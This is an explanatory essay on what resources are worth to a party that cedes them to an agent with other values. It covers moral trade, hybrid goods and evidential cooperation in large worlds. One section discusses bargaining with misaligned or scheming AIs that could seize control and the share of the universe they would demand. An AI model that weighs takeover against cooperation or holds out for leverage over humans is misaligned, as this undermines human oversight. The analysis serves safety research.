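# How much value resources keep in the hands of agents who cooperate with other value systems

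## Valuing resources that someone else controls

Resources can matter to people who do not control them. A civilization that gives up a region of space still cares what happens there, and people who expect AI systems to take charge of the future still care how it goes. Philosophers, decision theorists and writers on the long-term future have asked how much such people lose when another agent takes over. They might not lose everything even if the new owner has different values, because it may trade or have reasons to be considerate towards agents it will never meet.

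Suppose the owners of a galaxy plan to fill it with people leading happy lives, but it passes instead to a collector who wants galaxies the way other people want stamps and will arrange its stars in rows. (*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses the comparison with stamps for a selfish taste that keeps growing with wealth.) The original owners see nothing good in rows of stars. How much is the galaxy now worth to them?

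The galaxy is worth nothing to the owners if the collector only collects. It is worth something to them if the collector gives back a tenth of it in return for something the collector wants more. If the collector uses the galaxy to threaten people the owners care about, the owners would have done better to leave it empty.

### The terms of the account

Call the former owners the ceding party and the collector the holder. The ceding party's values are the measure throughout. On that measure the galaxy counts as 1 if all of it serves the ceding party's values and as 0 if it stays empty. In the holder's hands it is worth

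d + t − h

where d is value overlap, t is what the holder's cooperation adds, and h is the harm from threats and other hostile dealings. The cost of ceding control is then

k − (d + t − h)

where k is what the ceding party would achieve with control, its own trades included. The letters are shorthand introduced here; the works discussed below do not use them.

Value overlap, d, is how much the ceding party values what the holder does for the holder's own reasons. For the collector, d is 0. It would be positive if the rows of stars needed caretakers who enjoyed their lives, and negative if the caretakers suffered. Kindness also raises d, because a holder that helps others out of kindness is acting for its own reasons.

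People disagree about how large d would be if the holder were a misaligned AI, which Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, defines as an AI whose values differ greatly from what the species that first created it intended. By this definition, an AI that faithfully serves the aliens who created it is not misaligned, however strange their values. The essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* traces low estimates of d to the stereotype of a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that wants nothing but paperclips. The evidence for this includes a Twitter poll, which is weak evidence, and the low estimates could be correct even if they came from the stereotype. There is also a separate reason to expect a low d. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible. They may still disagree about which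 experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If most of the achievable value depends on getting such details right, each may think a galaxy controlled by the other would be nearly wasted. I would not infer from this that d is always tiny, because the argument assumes that value is this sensitive to detail, which can be doubted.

 

It is also easy to confuse whether a holder's welfare matters with whether its projects matter. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* distinguishes an AI with morally desirable preferences from an AI that is a moral patient, meaning a being whose suffering should concern us. The collector might be able to suffer, and the owners might owe it decent treatment, even if its rows of stars were worthless.

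The term t needs more care than d, because whatever the holder spends on the ceding party's values it no longer spends on its own. Suppose the holder devotes a share s of the galaxy to the ceding party and keeps the rest, and suppose that twice the resources are worth twice as much to the ceding party. Without hostile dealings the galaxy is worth s + (1 − s)d. Subtract d, which the ceding party would have had anyway, and what remains is

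t = s(1 − d).

A tenth of the collector's galaxy adds 0.1, since d is 0, but a tenth of a galaxy adds only 0.05 if its holder already uses it half as well as the ceding party would like. A holder that spends some of its resources on values other than its own is a partial steward, and s measures the degree.

Someone also has to give something up in return for the holder's cooperation, and that may be an agent who shares the ceding party's values. Suppose the collector gives up its tenth because distant agents who share the owners' values do something for it in return, and doing so loses 0.06 on the owners' scale. Owners who care about what happens everywhere should then subtract that loss from 0.1 and set t at 0.04, while owners who care only about their own galaxy can set it at 0.1.

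In Forethought's example of a threat, which is relevant to h, Bob cares about the treatment of animals and Alice does not, so she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he complies, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. For the galaxy, h covers threats that the holder makes or provokes. Threats that the ceding party would face if it kept control reduce k instead.

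Setting k at 1 is usually a mistake. It can be lower because the owners might quarrel over the galaxy or never work out what they want from it. The gap is largest when the ceding party is one person with definite values and "keeping control" means that humanity as a whole keeps it. William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Convergence and Compromise*, puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it might be. But k can also exceed 1, because the owners can trade too. Forethought describes "hybrid goods", such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom would both prefer this to splitting the resources.

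Cooperation therefore reduces what a party loses by ceding control only if it benefits that party more when the holder has control than when the party itself does. For example, let d and h be 0, and let k be 1 without trade, so the loss from ceding control is 1. If trade adds 0.2 to what the ceding party gets regardless of who has control, the galaxy is worth 0.2 to that party under the collector and 1.2 under the owners, and the loss is still 1.

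### How much a share is worth, and where

The formula for t assumed that values are linear, so that twice the resources are worth twice as much. Many values have diminishing returns, so each additional unit is worth less than the last. If the value of a share to the owners grows with its square root, one hundredth of the galaxy gives them a tenth of the full value, and a quarter gives them half. With linear values, they would get one hundredth and a quarter.

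Linear values need not be altruistic. The collector's values are linear, for example. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a good that everyone appreciates, and who value both in proportion to quantity. If such a person loses a galaxy to a holder who spends it all on the widely appreciated good, d is 0.001.

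Values also differ in how far they reach. Local values concern only oneself or one's own region. Under Finnveden's demanding definition, an agent has universe-wide values if, when it could affect enough of the universe beyond the reach of any signal, the effects there would dominate its choice. A person can hold such values as one part of a mixed outlook, which Finnveden suspects is the more realistic description of most humans. Universe-wide values need not be widespread. An agent might care about the number of stars in neat rows throughout the universe and be the only agent anywhere who does.

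Reach and diminishing returns together can greatly change the answer. Forethought describes a hypothetical society in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants the greatest total welfare. The majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes every other accessible galaxy, and each side gets nearly everything it wanted. A holder that took all the accessible galaxies and gave back one would therefore have a t close to 1 for the majority, while the same gift would be almost worthless to the minority.

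A party whose values level off only at the scale of the whole universe is in the same position as the minority when it values a single galaxy. One galaxy adds so little to the universe that the party's values are close to linear over that range.

### Dealing with agents one cannot reach

Two parties interact causally when they can trade, communicate or fight. Moral trade is a cooperative form of causal interaction, an exchange that leaves each side better off by its own moral view. Acausal interaction relies on correlation or prediction between agents who cannot affect each other physically. The main example is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in which an agent benefits the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere benefit its own. Caspar Oesterheld introduced the idea in 2017 under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality".

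Whether ECL makes sense depends on an old dispute about rational choice. Evidential decision theorists hold that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world, while causal decision theorists hold that only an act's effects should count.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent who can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an evidential decision theorist values taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. With these prizes, taking one box would still have the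 higher value if the predictor were right only 50.1 per cent of the time. A causal decision theorist answers that the choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box. If the chance that it is full is p, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

The problem starts to resemble ECL if a twin replaces the predictor. Two isolated players who know they think alike each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. An evidential decision theorist cooperates because doing so is strong evidence that the twin is cooperating too. A causal decision theorist accepts that evidence but doesn't cooperate, because their choice can't cause the twin to cooperate.

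One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and some add that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction, even though the act itself is irrational. Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (online 2022) that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39 per cent of the 1,071 philosophers who answered in 2020 accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31 per cent towards one. Decision theorists favoured two boxes more strongly, by 73 per cent to 21 per cent among the 48 counted in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same data.

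That is a serious objection to using evidential reasoning to guide one's own choices, but it has much less bearing on t, because a collector who is an evidential decision theorist may spend part of the galaxy on other agents' values even if every philosopher considers this irrational.

### Will the holder serve our values, and should we count the holder's?

ECL can affect the owners' thinking in two ways, which Finnveden treats separately. First, it can affect their prediction of whether the collector will serve their values, which goes into t. Second, it can give them reason to count the collector's values, and so to mind less if it gets its rows of stars. This second effect concerns what the owners should do, and it may not depend on the particular collector they face.

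Finnveden suggests that an AI sympathetic to ECL might leave humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone. The AI would have an ECL-based reason to do this only if some distant agents cared specifically about preserving young civilizations, and preferred that to the other things the AI could do for them with the same resources. The owners can expect a share even if they are committed two-boxers, because their own decision theory does not matter here.

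Counting the collector's values makes sense only if the owners' choice is evidence about what distant agents with those values will choose. If it is, then giving the collector what it wants is evidence that those distant agents are making similar concessions to the owners' values. Finnveden finds such a correlation more plausible with evolved aliens than with misaligned AIs, whose minds and situations probably differ more from ours, and is unsure whether it holds for AIs at all.

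The two questions can have different answers. A collector may share its galaxy for reasons that give the owners no evidence about anyone. Or it may keep every star, while distant agents who also love rows of stars are eager to cooperate and make decisions that correlate with the owners'. In that case, t is 0, but the owners still have some reason to mind the loss less. Their return arrives in other parts of the universe, so they should not count it in this galaxy's value.

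The owners may also care about the collector's wishes without expecting anything in return. The essay *Being nicer than Clippy* says that niceness involves responding directly to the preferences of the agents one deals with. If the owners are nice in this way, they already value the collector's satisfaction, and it belongs in d. An owner who feels inclined to satisfy the collector's wishes could easily count that intuition twice, and so should work out whether it comes from niceness or from ECL before adding anything for either.

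## Moral trade between parties who can deal with each other

The simplest reason for the collector to give back part of the galaxy is that somebody offers something in return. *Moral Trade*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2015), gives the standard account of exchanges between people with different moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer in the meat industry. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, and he eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that she will give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if he becomes a vegetarian. Paul does not think animals matter morally, but by accepting a small inconvenience he gets several hundred dollars a year for a cause he cares about. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

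Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. This includes cases where only one side gains morally, as when Victoria pays a stranger to give up meat and the stranger agrees only for the money. The definition excludes two charities that swap a car for a website redesign, because they trade to meet different needs and would do so even if they agreed about morality. This distinction matters little to the owners of the galaxy. They care what happens to the stars, and a collector's reasons for giving some back don't change how many are returned.

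### What a trade needs

Ord represents each option open to two parties as a pair of numbers, one for its worth on each party's moral view. One option is the default, which is what happens if they don't trade. Neither party will freely accept an option it considers worse than the default, so a trade has to be at least as good as the default on both views and better on at least one. If several options meet this condition, the parties bargain over which to choose, and the bargaining can waste much of the possible gain.

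Sometimes no available option is better for both parties than acting alone, so they have to construct one. Ord imagines two people who would achieve more by working together on one project, although each would rather work alone than join the other's. Suppose working alone is worth 5 to each, and working together is worth 9 to the person whose project they choose and 4 to the other. Neither will agree to join the other's project, but choosing the project by coin toss is worth an expected 6.5 to each. Alternatively, the person whose project they choose could compensate the other by redirecting some charitable donations, which Ord thinks will usually work better than a lottery.

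A trade also needs trust, because Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats. Ord calls this a problem of factual trust. As in commerce, the parties can check on each other and end the deal if someone cheats, or they can put money in escrow that a cheater would forfeit.

What Ord calls counterfactual trust is harder to establish. Victoria has to believe that Paul would have kept eating meat without the deal, and Paul himself may not know whether he would have. Contract law cannot help, and a longer deal makes the problem worse. In the galaxy case, the problem is telling t from d. If the collector always meant to employ happy caretakers, a promise to employ them adds nothing to t, but the collector still has a strong incentive to charge for it.

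The prospect of trade can also change what people do before any trade takes place. Someone who cares nothing for animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. The gain from a trade should therefore be measured against what the parties would have done if nobody had expected one. Ord doubts that such incentives would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they strongly believed that the offers made things worse. This is less reassuring about a holder who sets out to do harm unless someone pays than about people who take up bad habits for profit. Such a holder is making a threat, which belongs in h.

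### Where the gains come from

Victoria and Paul gain because they have different priorities. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists differences that could still matter to a technologically advanced society. One group may want stars with habitable planets while another wants to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some people may care especially about our own solar system, or want resources soon, while others don't mind where or when they get theirs. Some groups may also be more willing than others to accept a claim to a distant galaxy that aliens might already occupy.

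Parties who want opposite things can still gain from trade if they also share another goal. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, but they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Both can gain from this trade despite some disagreement about whose donation would have achieved more. If each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each regards the two opposed donations as equivalent to $500 for their own side. Each should then prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

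Comparative advantage is another source of gain. Suppose the collector's galaxy could support 10 units of happy life or 10 rows of stars, and the owners' galaxy could support 2 units or 8 rows. Without trade, the owners get 2 units and the collector gets 10 rows. If the owners fill their galaxy with rows and the collector devotes half of its own to happy life, the owners get 5 units and the collector gets 13 rows. Both gain, although the collector's galaxy is better for either purpose.

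The parties can also look for a hybrid good, which serves two views with the same resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes two people who each control a galaxy. Acting alone, the one who cares about pleasure would create a society with as much bliss as possible, and the one who cares about freedom would create a society where everyone is perfectly free. Each could instead change their society in ways that make it slightly worse by their own standard but much better by the other's.

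If the best possible use of one galaxy is worth 1 on each view, and each person initially gets nothing from the other's galaxy, each starts with 1. If both then give up 5 per cent of the value they get from their own galaxy, and this gives the other person 40 per cent of the value they could get from that galaxy, each ends up with 0.95 + 0.4 = 1.35.

The gain from trade cannot get much larger if both people have linear values. Each person's total is the sum of what the two galaxies are worth to them, and neither galaxy can be worth more than 1, so the total cannot exceed 2, twice what each person had at the start. Even a hybrid that achieved 99.999 per cent of the possible value on both views would only bring them very close to that limit. They have less to gain if their views already overlap. If each person got 0.2 from the other's galaxy without any trade, they would start at 1.2 and could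 increase their total by at most two thirds.

Many hybrids would not be worth making. For linear values, a hybrid that achieves a share a of the possible pleasure and a share b of the possible freedom improves on dividing the resources only if a + b is greater than 1. A society with 40 per cent of each is worse for both people than an even split, which gives each of them 50 per cent.

The twofold limit also depends on the parties starting with equal resources. A linear party that starts with a fraction f of its maximum possible value can multiply that value by at most 1/f. If the pleasure lover controlled only 1 per cent of the resources, its limit would be a hundredfold. The freedom lover would start with 99 per cent of the possible freedom and refuse any hybrid that offered less. But both would gain from a hybrid with 99.5 per cent of the possible freedom and 40 per cent of the possible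 pleasure, which would give the pleasure lover forty times as much as before.

A party that starts small can therefore do very well if others can provide what it wants while giving up little. Adding more parties is less promising. A hundred parties with a galaxy each could in theory also gain a hundredfold, but only if some hybrid were nearly the best possible thing according to all hundred views. Forethought doubts that such a hybrid would usually exist, and expects larger gains from goods that many parties all value a little.

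MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even two parties would gain much from trade when both have linear values, because the most efficient way to satisfy each is probably very specific. Similar views can be especially hard to combine. In their example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but favour different deities, and no activity worships both. Each would gain more from trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

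Hybrids also let a ceding party do more for the other party with the same sacrifice. Suppose the freedom lover is a partial steward who will sacrifice 5 per cent of a galaxy's value for the pleasure lover's sake. Setting aside a twentieth of the galaxy raises t by 0.05, whereas making the same sacrifice through the hybrid above raises t by 0.4.

### When a small share is enough

When one side's values have diminishing returns, a small share of resources can satisfy it almost completely, as the Milky Way did for the majority that wanted only a common-sense utopia. Suppose that a hundredth of the galaxy is enough for the owners, and that the collector's values are linear. If the owners have anything that the collector values more than that hundredth, they can trade it for their share.

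The collector still has to get something in return. It loses the same hundredth however much the owners value their share, and their enthusiasm gives it no reason to give the share away. A holder with linear values and no interest in the owners will keep even the last hundredth, although it would lose almost nothing by giving it up.

A holder is more likely to make such a gift if each extra unit of resources adds less value for it than the last. If the galaxy's value to the collector grew with the square root of the amount it kept, giving up a tenth would reduce that value by about 5 per cent, and giving up a hundredth by about half a per cent. Even a weak reason to share, such as a slight fondness for the previous owners, could then be enough.

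### How much a minority could secure

*Convergence and Compromise* applies these ideas to a future in which only some people want what is best and the rest want other things. Those who want what is best could be as few as one person in a million, weighted by power, or about 8,000 people today. In *Better Futures*, a collection that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) counts a future as mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one.

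MacAskill and Moorhouse think a minority whose values are easy to satisfy could get nearly everything it wants with a tiny share of the resources. They compare it to a multi-millionaire who loves Roman coins showing Julius Caesar and could buy most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because other people want them less. Similarly, a few people who care about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds well, if doing so takes few resources.

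MacAskill and Moorhouse expect trade to fail mainly on linear views. If a linear minority can't gain much from hybrids, its success depends on how much it controls before it trades. Altruists may not control much, even though few other people today have any use for whole galaxies, because great wealth could lead selfish people to spend more on whichever of their desires never level off. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if 1 person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists will make up about 1 in 100 of the people with roughly linear values. If those people hold equal shares, the altruists together start with a hundredth of the resources, far short of half, and they may not agree with one another.

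Threats would make the outlook worse on most other views as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if carrying out threats uses up a small but meaningful share of resources, a mostly great future is likely only on views where value has a ceiling, goods and bads count towards one total, and bads don't weigh much more than goods.

So far people have done little moral trade. In the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states to swap votes, and several of the sites closed because their operators feared prosecution. In 2012 a site called Repledge was set up to match Republican and Democratic donors and send their money to charity instead. According to Ord, it went offline before any trades took place, probably because of unresolved legal questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent AI could remove some of these obstacles by finding suitable trades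 and making contracts that nobody can break. Such contracts would solve the problem of factual trust, but the problem of counterfactual trust could remain, because nobody could tell from a contract what a party would have done without it.

Institutions would matter too. A majority could ban something it has little use for but a minority values highly, just as most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs. And if a few people hold all the power, many views will have no one to trade on their behalf.

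### Parties with nothing left to offer

The coin enthusiast in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example has money to trade with. Owners who have ceded their galaxy and kept nothing are more like the animals in Ord's example, which benefit from Paul's change of diet only because Victoria pays for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about moral progress when they note that mistreated groups of people have often won better treatment by protesting and organising, which chickens can't do.

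Other people's trades could even leave the owners worse off. For example, the collector might sell part of the galaxy to someone whose plans the owners find much worse than rows of stars. Ord says a moral trade is guaranteed to be an improvement only by the standards of those who take part. He expects the harm to outsiders to be outweighed if people of all views trade enough, but a party that can't trade at all has no gains from its own trades to offset the harm.

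If surviving allies who share the owners' values control another galaxy, they can offer the collector something in return for better treatment of the first one. Owners with universe-wide values gain from this only if the trade creates a surplus, for example through a hybrid good or a comparative advantage. If the allies merely swap a tenth of their galaxy for a tenth of the collector's, and the two are equally good for every purpose, those owners gain nothing.

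The owners could also make an agreement before they give up control, while they still have something to bargain with. Suppose the collector has a 90 per cent chance of taking the whole galaxy by force and will otherwise get nothing. If its values are linear, it will accept a peaceful transfer only if it keeps at least 90 per cent, which leaves the owners at most 10 per cent. Owners with linear values would gain nothing from this deal except avoiding the losses from a fight, because fighting would give them a 10 per cent chance of keeping everything.

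With diminishing returns, the agreement is worth much more. If each side values its share of the galaxy at the square root of that share, the collector will accept anything above 81 per cent, because the square root of 0.81 is 0.9, which is what fighting is worth to it. The owners could get almost 19 per cent, which is worth about 0.44 to them, compared with 0.1 from fighting.

The two sides have to make this kind of agreement before either knows who would win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out more generally that some deals benefit both parties only while they share uncertainty about the future. Waiting to learn more can make a deal impossible, but agreeing early means making a lasting commitment before having much time to reflect on one's values.

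The agreement also has to hold after the transfer of power. Once the collector has the galaxy, it would do better by its own values to keep the owners' 19 per cent as well. Escrow works for Victoria and Paul because neither can take the money back. The owners would need a similar safeguard, such as weapons, a court or a machine that the collector can't override, which means they couldn't cede everything.

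Without such protection, the owners depend on the collector to keep its word. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism, which judge acts by their results, a trader should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it won't damage the trader's reputation. Someone who believes that breaking promises is wrong in itself is therefore a better trading partner. A collector who cares only about rows of stars is a bad trading partner, unless it still has to deal with others who will learn how it treated the owners.

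### Deals with AI systems

Recent proposals for deals with misaligned AIs try to make agreements enforceable and promises believable. In most of them, humans hold the resources. The AI gives up a chance to seize control, or reveals that it is misaligned, and relies on humans to pay it later.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) calculates what share of the universe an AI with linear values would demand in return for cooperating with humans. If the AI has a probability p of taking over the universe, gets nothing if it tries and fails, and believes with probability q that humans will keep their promise, it will cooperate only if the promised share exceeds p/q. When p is 50 per cent, the AI will demand more than half of the universe if it trusts humans completely, and more than 98 per cent if q is only 51 per cent.

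An AI with sharply diminishing returns to wealth could accept a far smaller payment. Forethought gives it the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. With the same 50 per cent chance of takeover and 51 per cent confidence that it would be paid, it would cooperate for about $394. But if its confidence fell below 50 per cent, no payment would be large enough, because it would value even an offer of unlimited wealth less than attempting takeover. Developers would therefore have to train AIs to have such values and then persuade them that the offer is genuine.

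That second task is difficult because humans control much of what AIs see and regularly test them with invented situations. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that developers not deceive AIs about deals, and Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops the idea of a written policy on when a company will be honest with them. *Risk-Averse AIs* also suggests charitable trusts with a legal duty to fulfil reasonable requests from AIs, and a legal right for AIs to own property and make contracts. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritising deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, which reduces the need to trust distant promises.

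These measures might help humans keep control, but would be of little use once they had lost it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on AIs too weak to have a good chance of taking over, because a stronger one might demand a substantial share of control over the future. An AI that is nearly certain to succeed has little reason to accept any deal. If it takes over, a human honesty policy won't bind it, and human courts may be unable to.

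## Cooperation between distant agents whose decisions are correlated

Owners who have given up their galaxy have nothing left to offer the collector, and they can't punish it for breaking a promise. The collector might still share with them if it treats its own decision as evidence of what distant agents will decide. Sharing for this reason is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Oesterheld set out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017).

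### A dilemma between near-copies

Chi and Aldred's *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024) describes the twins' dilemma with dollar payoffs. You and an exact copy of you can each either take $1 or give the other player $2. You never meet again, and each of you cares only about your own money. Game theorists call giving the $2 "cooperating" and taking the $1 "defecting".

| | The copy gives | The copy keeps |
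|---|---|---|
| **You give** | $2 each | you $0, copy $3 |
| **You keep** | you $3, copy $0 | $1 each |

Keeping leaves you $1 better off whatever the other agent chooses. But an exact copy of you will choose as you do, so you will each end up with $1 if you keep and $2 if you don't.

A near-copy, such as an identical twin or a copy made a year ago, might choose differently from you. Suppose it makes the same choice as you with probability m, whichever choice you make. To an evidential decision theorist, giving is worth 2m dollars and keeping is worth 1 + 2(1 − m), so giving is better if m is above 75 per cent. At 80 per cent, giving is worth $1.60 and keeping $1.40. At 70 per cent, giving is worth $1.40 and keeping $1.60.

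Oesterheld derives a general rule. If help costs the giver c and is worth b to the receiver, an evidential decision theorist should help when

b × (P(C|C) − P(C|D)) > c.

P(C|C) is the probability that the other player cooperates given that you do, and P(C|D) is the probability that it cooperates given that you don't. The difference measures what Chi and Aldred call acausal influence, although neither player's choice affects the other's. If the players make the same choice 80 per cent of the time, the influence is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and cooperating is worthwhile only if help is worth more to the recipient than five thirds of what the helper gives up.

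Influence also depends on why an agent acts. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter tried a similar game on twenty friends and colleagues, and fourteen defected. One of the six cooperators had flipped a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to print that he had defected. Cooperating because of an evidential argument is little evidence of what such people will do. Oesterheld points out that acting for a particular reason gives you no evidence about agents who don't care about that reason. ECL therefore works only between agents who take evidential arguments seriously.

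### From copies to strangers

To extend the argument from near-copies to strangers across the universe, ECL needs five premises:

1. The universe contains many agents who reason about such choices in similar ways.
2. Some of these agents have different values.
3. The correlation between their decisions gives them a reason to act.
4. They care about what happens in places they can't reach.
5. Each can sometimes do more for the others' values than for its own with the same resources.

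None of these premises is certain, but if they all hold, an agent that promotes distant agents' values whenever it can do so at a small enough sacrifice to its own values has evidence that others are doing the same for it.

The universe could be large enough in several ways. Space may be infinite, our universe may be one bubble among many, as the theory of eternal inflation implies, or it may keep branching, as it does on the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics. Chi and Aldred note that only one of these has to be true. We don't know whether any of them is. No measurement can show that space is infinite, and intelligent life might be too rare in a finite universe. Chi and Aldred argue that we should still give extra weight to the possibility that there are many agents like us, because our decisions matter more if there are. Oesterheld makes the same argument but adds that it doesn't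 suit all values, since someone who cares about average welfare might have more influence in a small universe.

Everett branches close to ours would contain many agents whose decisions match ours, but most of them would probably share our values too, which would make them less useful as partners.

An infinite universe also makes it hard to say what cooperation achieves. If infinitely many agents each gain $2 instead of $1, ordinary arithmetic gives the same infinite total. This problem affects ordinary good deeds as well as ECL. Some ways of comparing infinite worlds avoid it, such as comparing totals within larger and larger regions of space.

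The second premise would fail if all rational agents came to hold the same values, because they would then have nothing to exchange. Oesterheld replies that agents use a decision theory to work out how to pursue their goals, whatever those are. He imagines twenty sadists who play Hofstadter's game for hours of torture instead of dollars. Each of them gets more of what they want if they all cooperate, even though other people would prefer them to defect. He also mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who agree that decisions should take account of more than their causal effects but have very different values. Two people from one planet are weak evidence about agents elsewhere in the universe, but they show that agents can agree on this point and still have different values.

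Causal decision theorists reject the third premise. Besides objecting to one-boxing, they argue that evidential reasoning gives bad medical advice. Suppose a gene causes throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum, while gum itself gives some protection against abscesses. People who chew gum die of abscesses more often than people who don't, so evidential reasoning seems to recommend giving it up. But because gum is protective, anyone who wants to live should chew it.

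Oesterheld has two answers. First, the link between gum and abscesses comes from a common cause, the gene, whereas similar agents make similar choices because they follow the same reasoning. Some decision theories recommend both chewing gum and cooperating with a copy. Second, the choice to chew gum may stop being evidence of the gene once people understand the situation. If the gene works by making people crave gum, a decision based on reading the medical research is little evidence of who has it.

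People who are undecided between the two theories might still cooperate, because much more is at stake if evidential reasoning is right and a vast number of agents are making similar choices. This seems reasonable for people who take both theories seriously, but it is less convincing for those who are almost certain that evidential reasoning is wrong, since their decision would depend on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

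The fourth premise excludes many people. A commenter on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, the version of Chi and Aldred's essay posted on the forum LessWrong, suspects that much of the scepticism about ECL comes from people who don't care much about distant events. Chi replies that ECL would indeed have less bearing on what such people should do. A collector that wants rows of stars only in its own galaxy gains nothing from distant cooperators, and it can't use its galaxy to help agents who don't care what happens there.

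Agents must also care about results, not just their own conduct. Oesterheld thinks most people do to some extent. In a survey of philosophers that he cites, fewer than a quarter described their values as consequentialist, but 68 per cent would divert a runaway trolley to save five people even though it would kill one.

For the fifth premise, he imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little remains. This person could reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to them, or create a flourishing society, which is worth 100 units to distant agents with other values. A distant art lover has filled her world with interesting things but neglected its suffering, which she could relieve with little loss to the art. Both gain if each promotes the other's values. Location can matter too, because an agent in a crowded region has more opportunities to keep the peace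 between civilisations than one in an empty region.

However, an agent's surroundings also shape its values, so it may often be the one best placed to pursue them. It is also hard to know what distant strangers want. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* suggests that broad guesses are possible now, such as that agents who think about ECL prefer having more resources, and that better guesses will be possible in future. Oesterheld adds that people manage to help one another although most can't describe their own values in detail. So agents could plausibly give some useful help, but help based on a rough guess may be worth little to an agent whose values depend on getting the details right.

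### Why many partners are not enough

In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, each of twenty players can keep $5 or give $2 to each of the other nineteen. Everyone gets $38 if all of them give and $5 if none do. To have a reason to give, a player needs an influence of 5/38, or about 0.13, over each of the others, compared with 0.5 in the two-player game. With billions of players, almost any influence might seem to be enough.

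Oesterheld argues that even if 99.99 per cent of agents are uncorrelated with us, the rest could number a billion. If our cooperation raises each one's probability of cooperating by 1 percentage point, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. A small influence over each of many agents almost certainly changes some of their decisions, provided those decisions are mostly independent of one another, so this differs from betting on one very unlikely event. For example, if each ball in a box of a million has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls.

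But some of those changes could be bad for us. In Hofstadter's game, each player wants money in a different bank account, but a large universe probably contains many agents who share our values. Their decisions are correlated with ours too, and when they give resources away, less is left for what we value. A collector that gives up a tenth of its galaxy should expect some other collectors to do the same, leaving fewer rows of stars in their galaxies as well.

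Chi and Aldred illustrate this with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values. You are neutral about what the other 990,000 want. Each agent can either produce $1 worth of what it values, or produce $3 worth of value and divide it equally among all million agents. Your choice makes each agent with your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to do the same, and each of the others 0.1 percentage points more likely.

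If you keep your resources, you get $1 and can expect about $20 from agents with your values who also keep theirs. If you share, you and those agents together contribute only about 63 cents to your values. But you can also expect 990 more of the other agents to share, and each spends 3 cents on your values, which adds $29.70. Sharing is therefore better, yielding about $30 for your values instead of $21.

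If you had half as much influence over the agents with other values, sharing would bring in only about $15.50, while keeping would still bring in $21. Having more agents doesn't make sharing the better choice. With a thousand times as many of each kind, sharing would bring in about $15,450 and keeping about $20,000.

To find the point where sharing starts to pay, consider what each change of mind is worth. If an agent with your values shares instead of keeping, your values lose $1 and get 3 cents back, a net loss of 97 cents. If an agent with other values does so, yours gain 3 cents. There are 99 agents of the second kind for each of the first, so with equal influence over both kinds, your values would gain $2.97 for every 97 cents they lost. Sharing pays if your influence over agents with other values is more than 0.97/2.97, or about 33 per cent, of your influence over those with your own.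 (This ignores the single dollar that you could keep yourself, which hardly matters in a large population.)

More generally, suppose that a fraction f of agents have your values and that sharing produces g times as much value as keeping. Sharing then pays if the ratio is greater than

(1 − gf) / (g(1 − f)).

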